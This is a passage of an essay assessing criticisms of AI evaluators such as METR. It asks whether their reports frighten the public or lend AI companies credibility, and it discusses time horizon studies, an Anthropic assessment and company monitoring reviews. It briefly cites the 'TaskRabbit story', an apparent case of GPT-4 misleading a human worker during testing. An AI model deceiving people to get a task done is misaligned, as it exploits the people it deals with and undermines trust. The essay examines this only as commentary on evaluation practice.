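Critics accuse evaluators both of frightening the public and of making AI companies look responsible. Good evidence supports the first complaint. The TaskRabbit story convinced many people that GPT-4 was more independent than it was. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that many readers had taken METR's original time horizon study as proof that AI able to replace most workers would arrive within five years. In fact, the study contained little about such AI, and it counted against the most aggressive forecasts. Rodriguez called the November assessment possibly the scariest AI report she had ever seen.

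In most of these cases, the alarm grew as others repeated the findings. Judging by its record, METR itself doesn't seem set on frightening people. It judged GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max unlikely to be catastrophically dangerous, and it published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. It depends on donors, some of whom presumably give because they are worried about AI, and that could affect which risks it studies. But an evaluator that exaggerated would lose credibility with the companies whose cooperation it needs.

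The complaint that evaluators lend companies credibility seems stronger, because it doesn't depend on anyone misreading anything. Anthropic brought METR in while preparing for what could be the largest share offering ever. Sam McCandlish then cited the assessment as an example of why evaluators are a good idea, while defending the removal of most of its best evidence. Even the alarming conclusion may have done the company little harm, since an investor could read "twice as fast" as good news. Brinsa, a consultant who writes about AI failures, accurately noted that METR controlled its methods and conclusions while Anthropic controlled the evidence.

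METR publicly contradicted its host over the acceleration threshold, which is the best evidence against the complaint that it exists to flatter companies.

METR's May assessment of four companies is more vulnerable because, according to Secure AI Now, a company could have dropped out at any point without any public record that it had taken part. If six companies had started and the two with the worst monitoring had left, the public would have read the same conclusions about the remaining four without knowing that two had left. METR could prevent this by announcing the participants before the work begins, although some companies might then refuse to take part.
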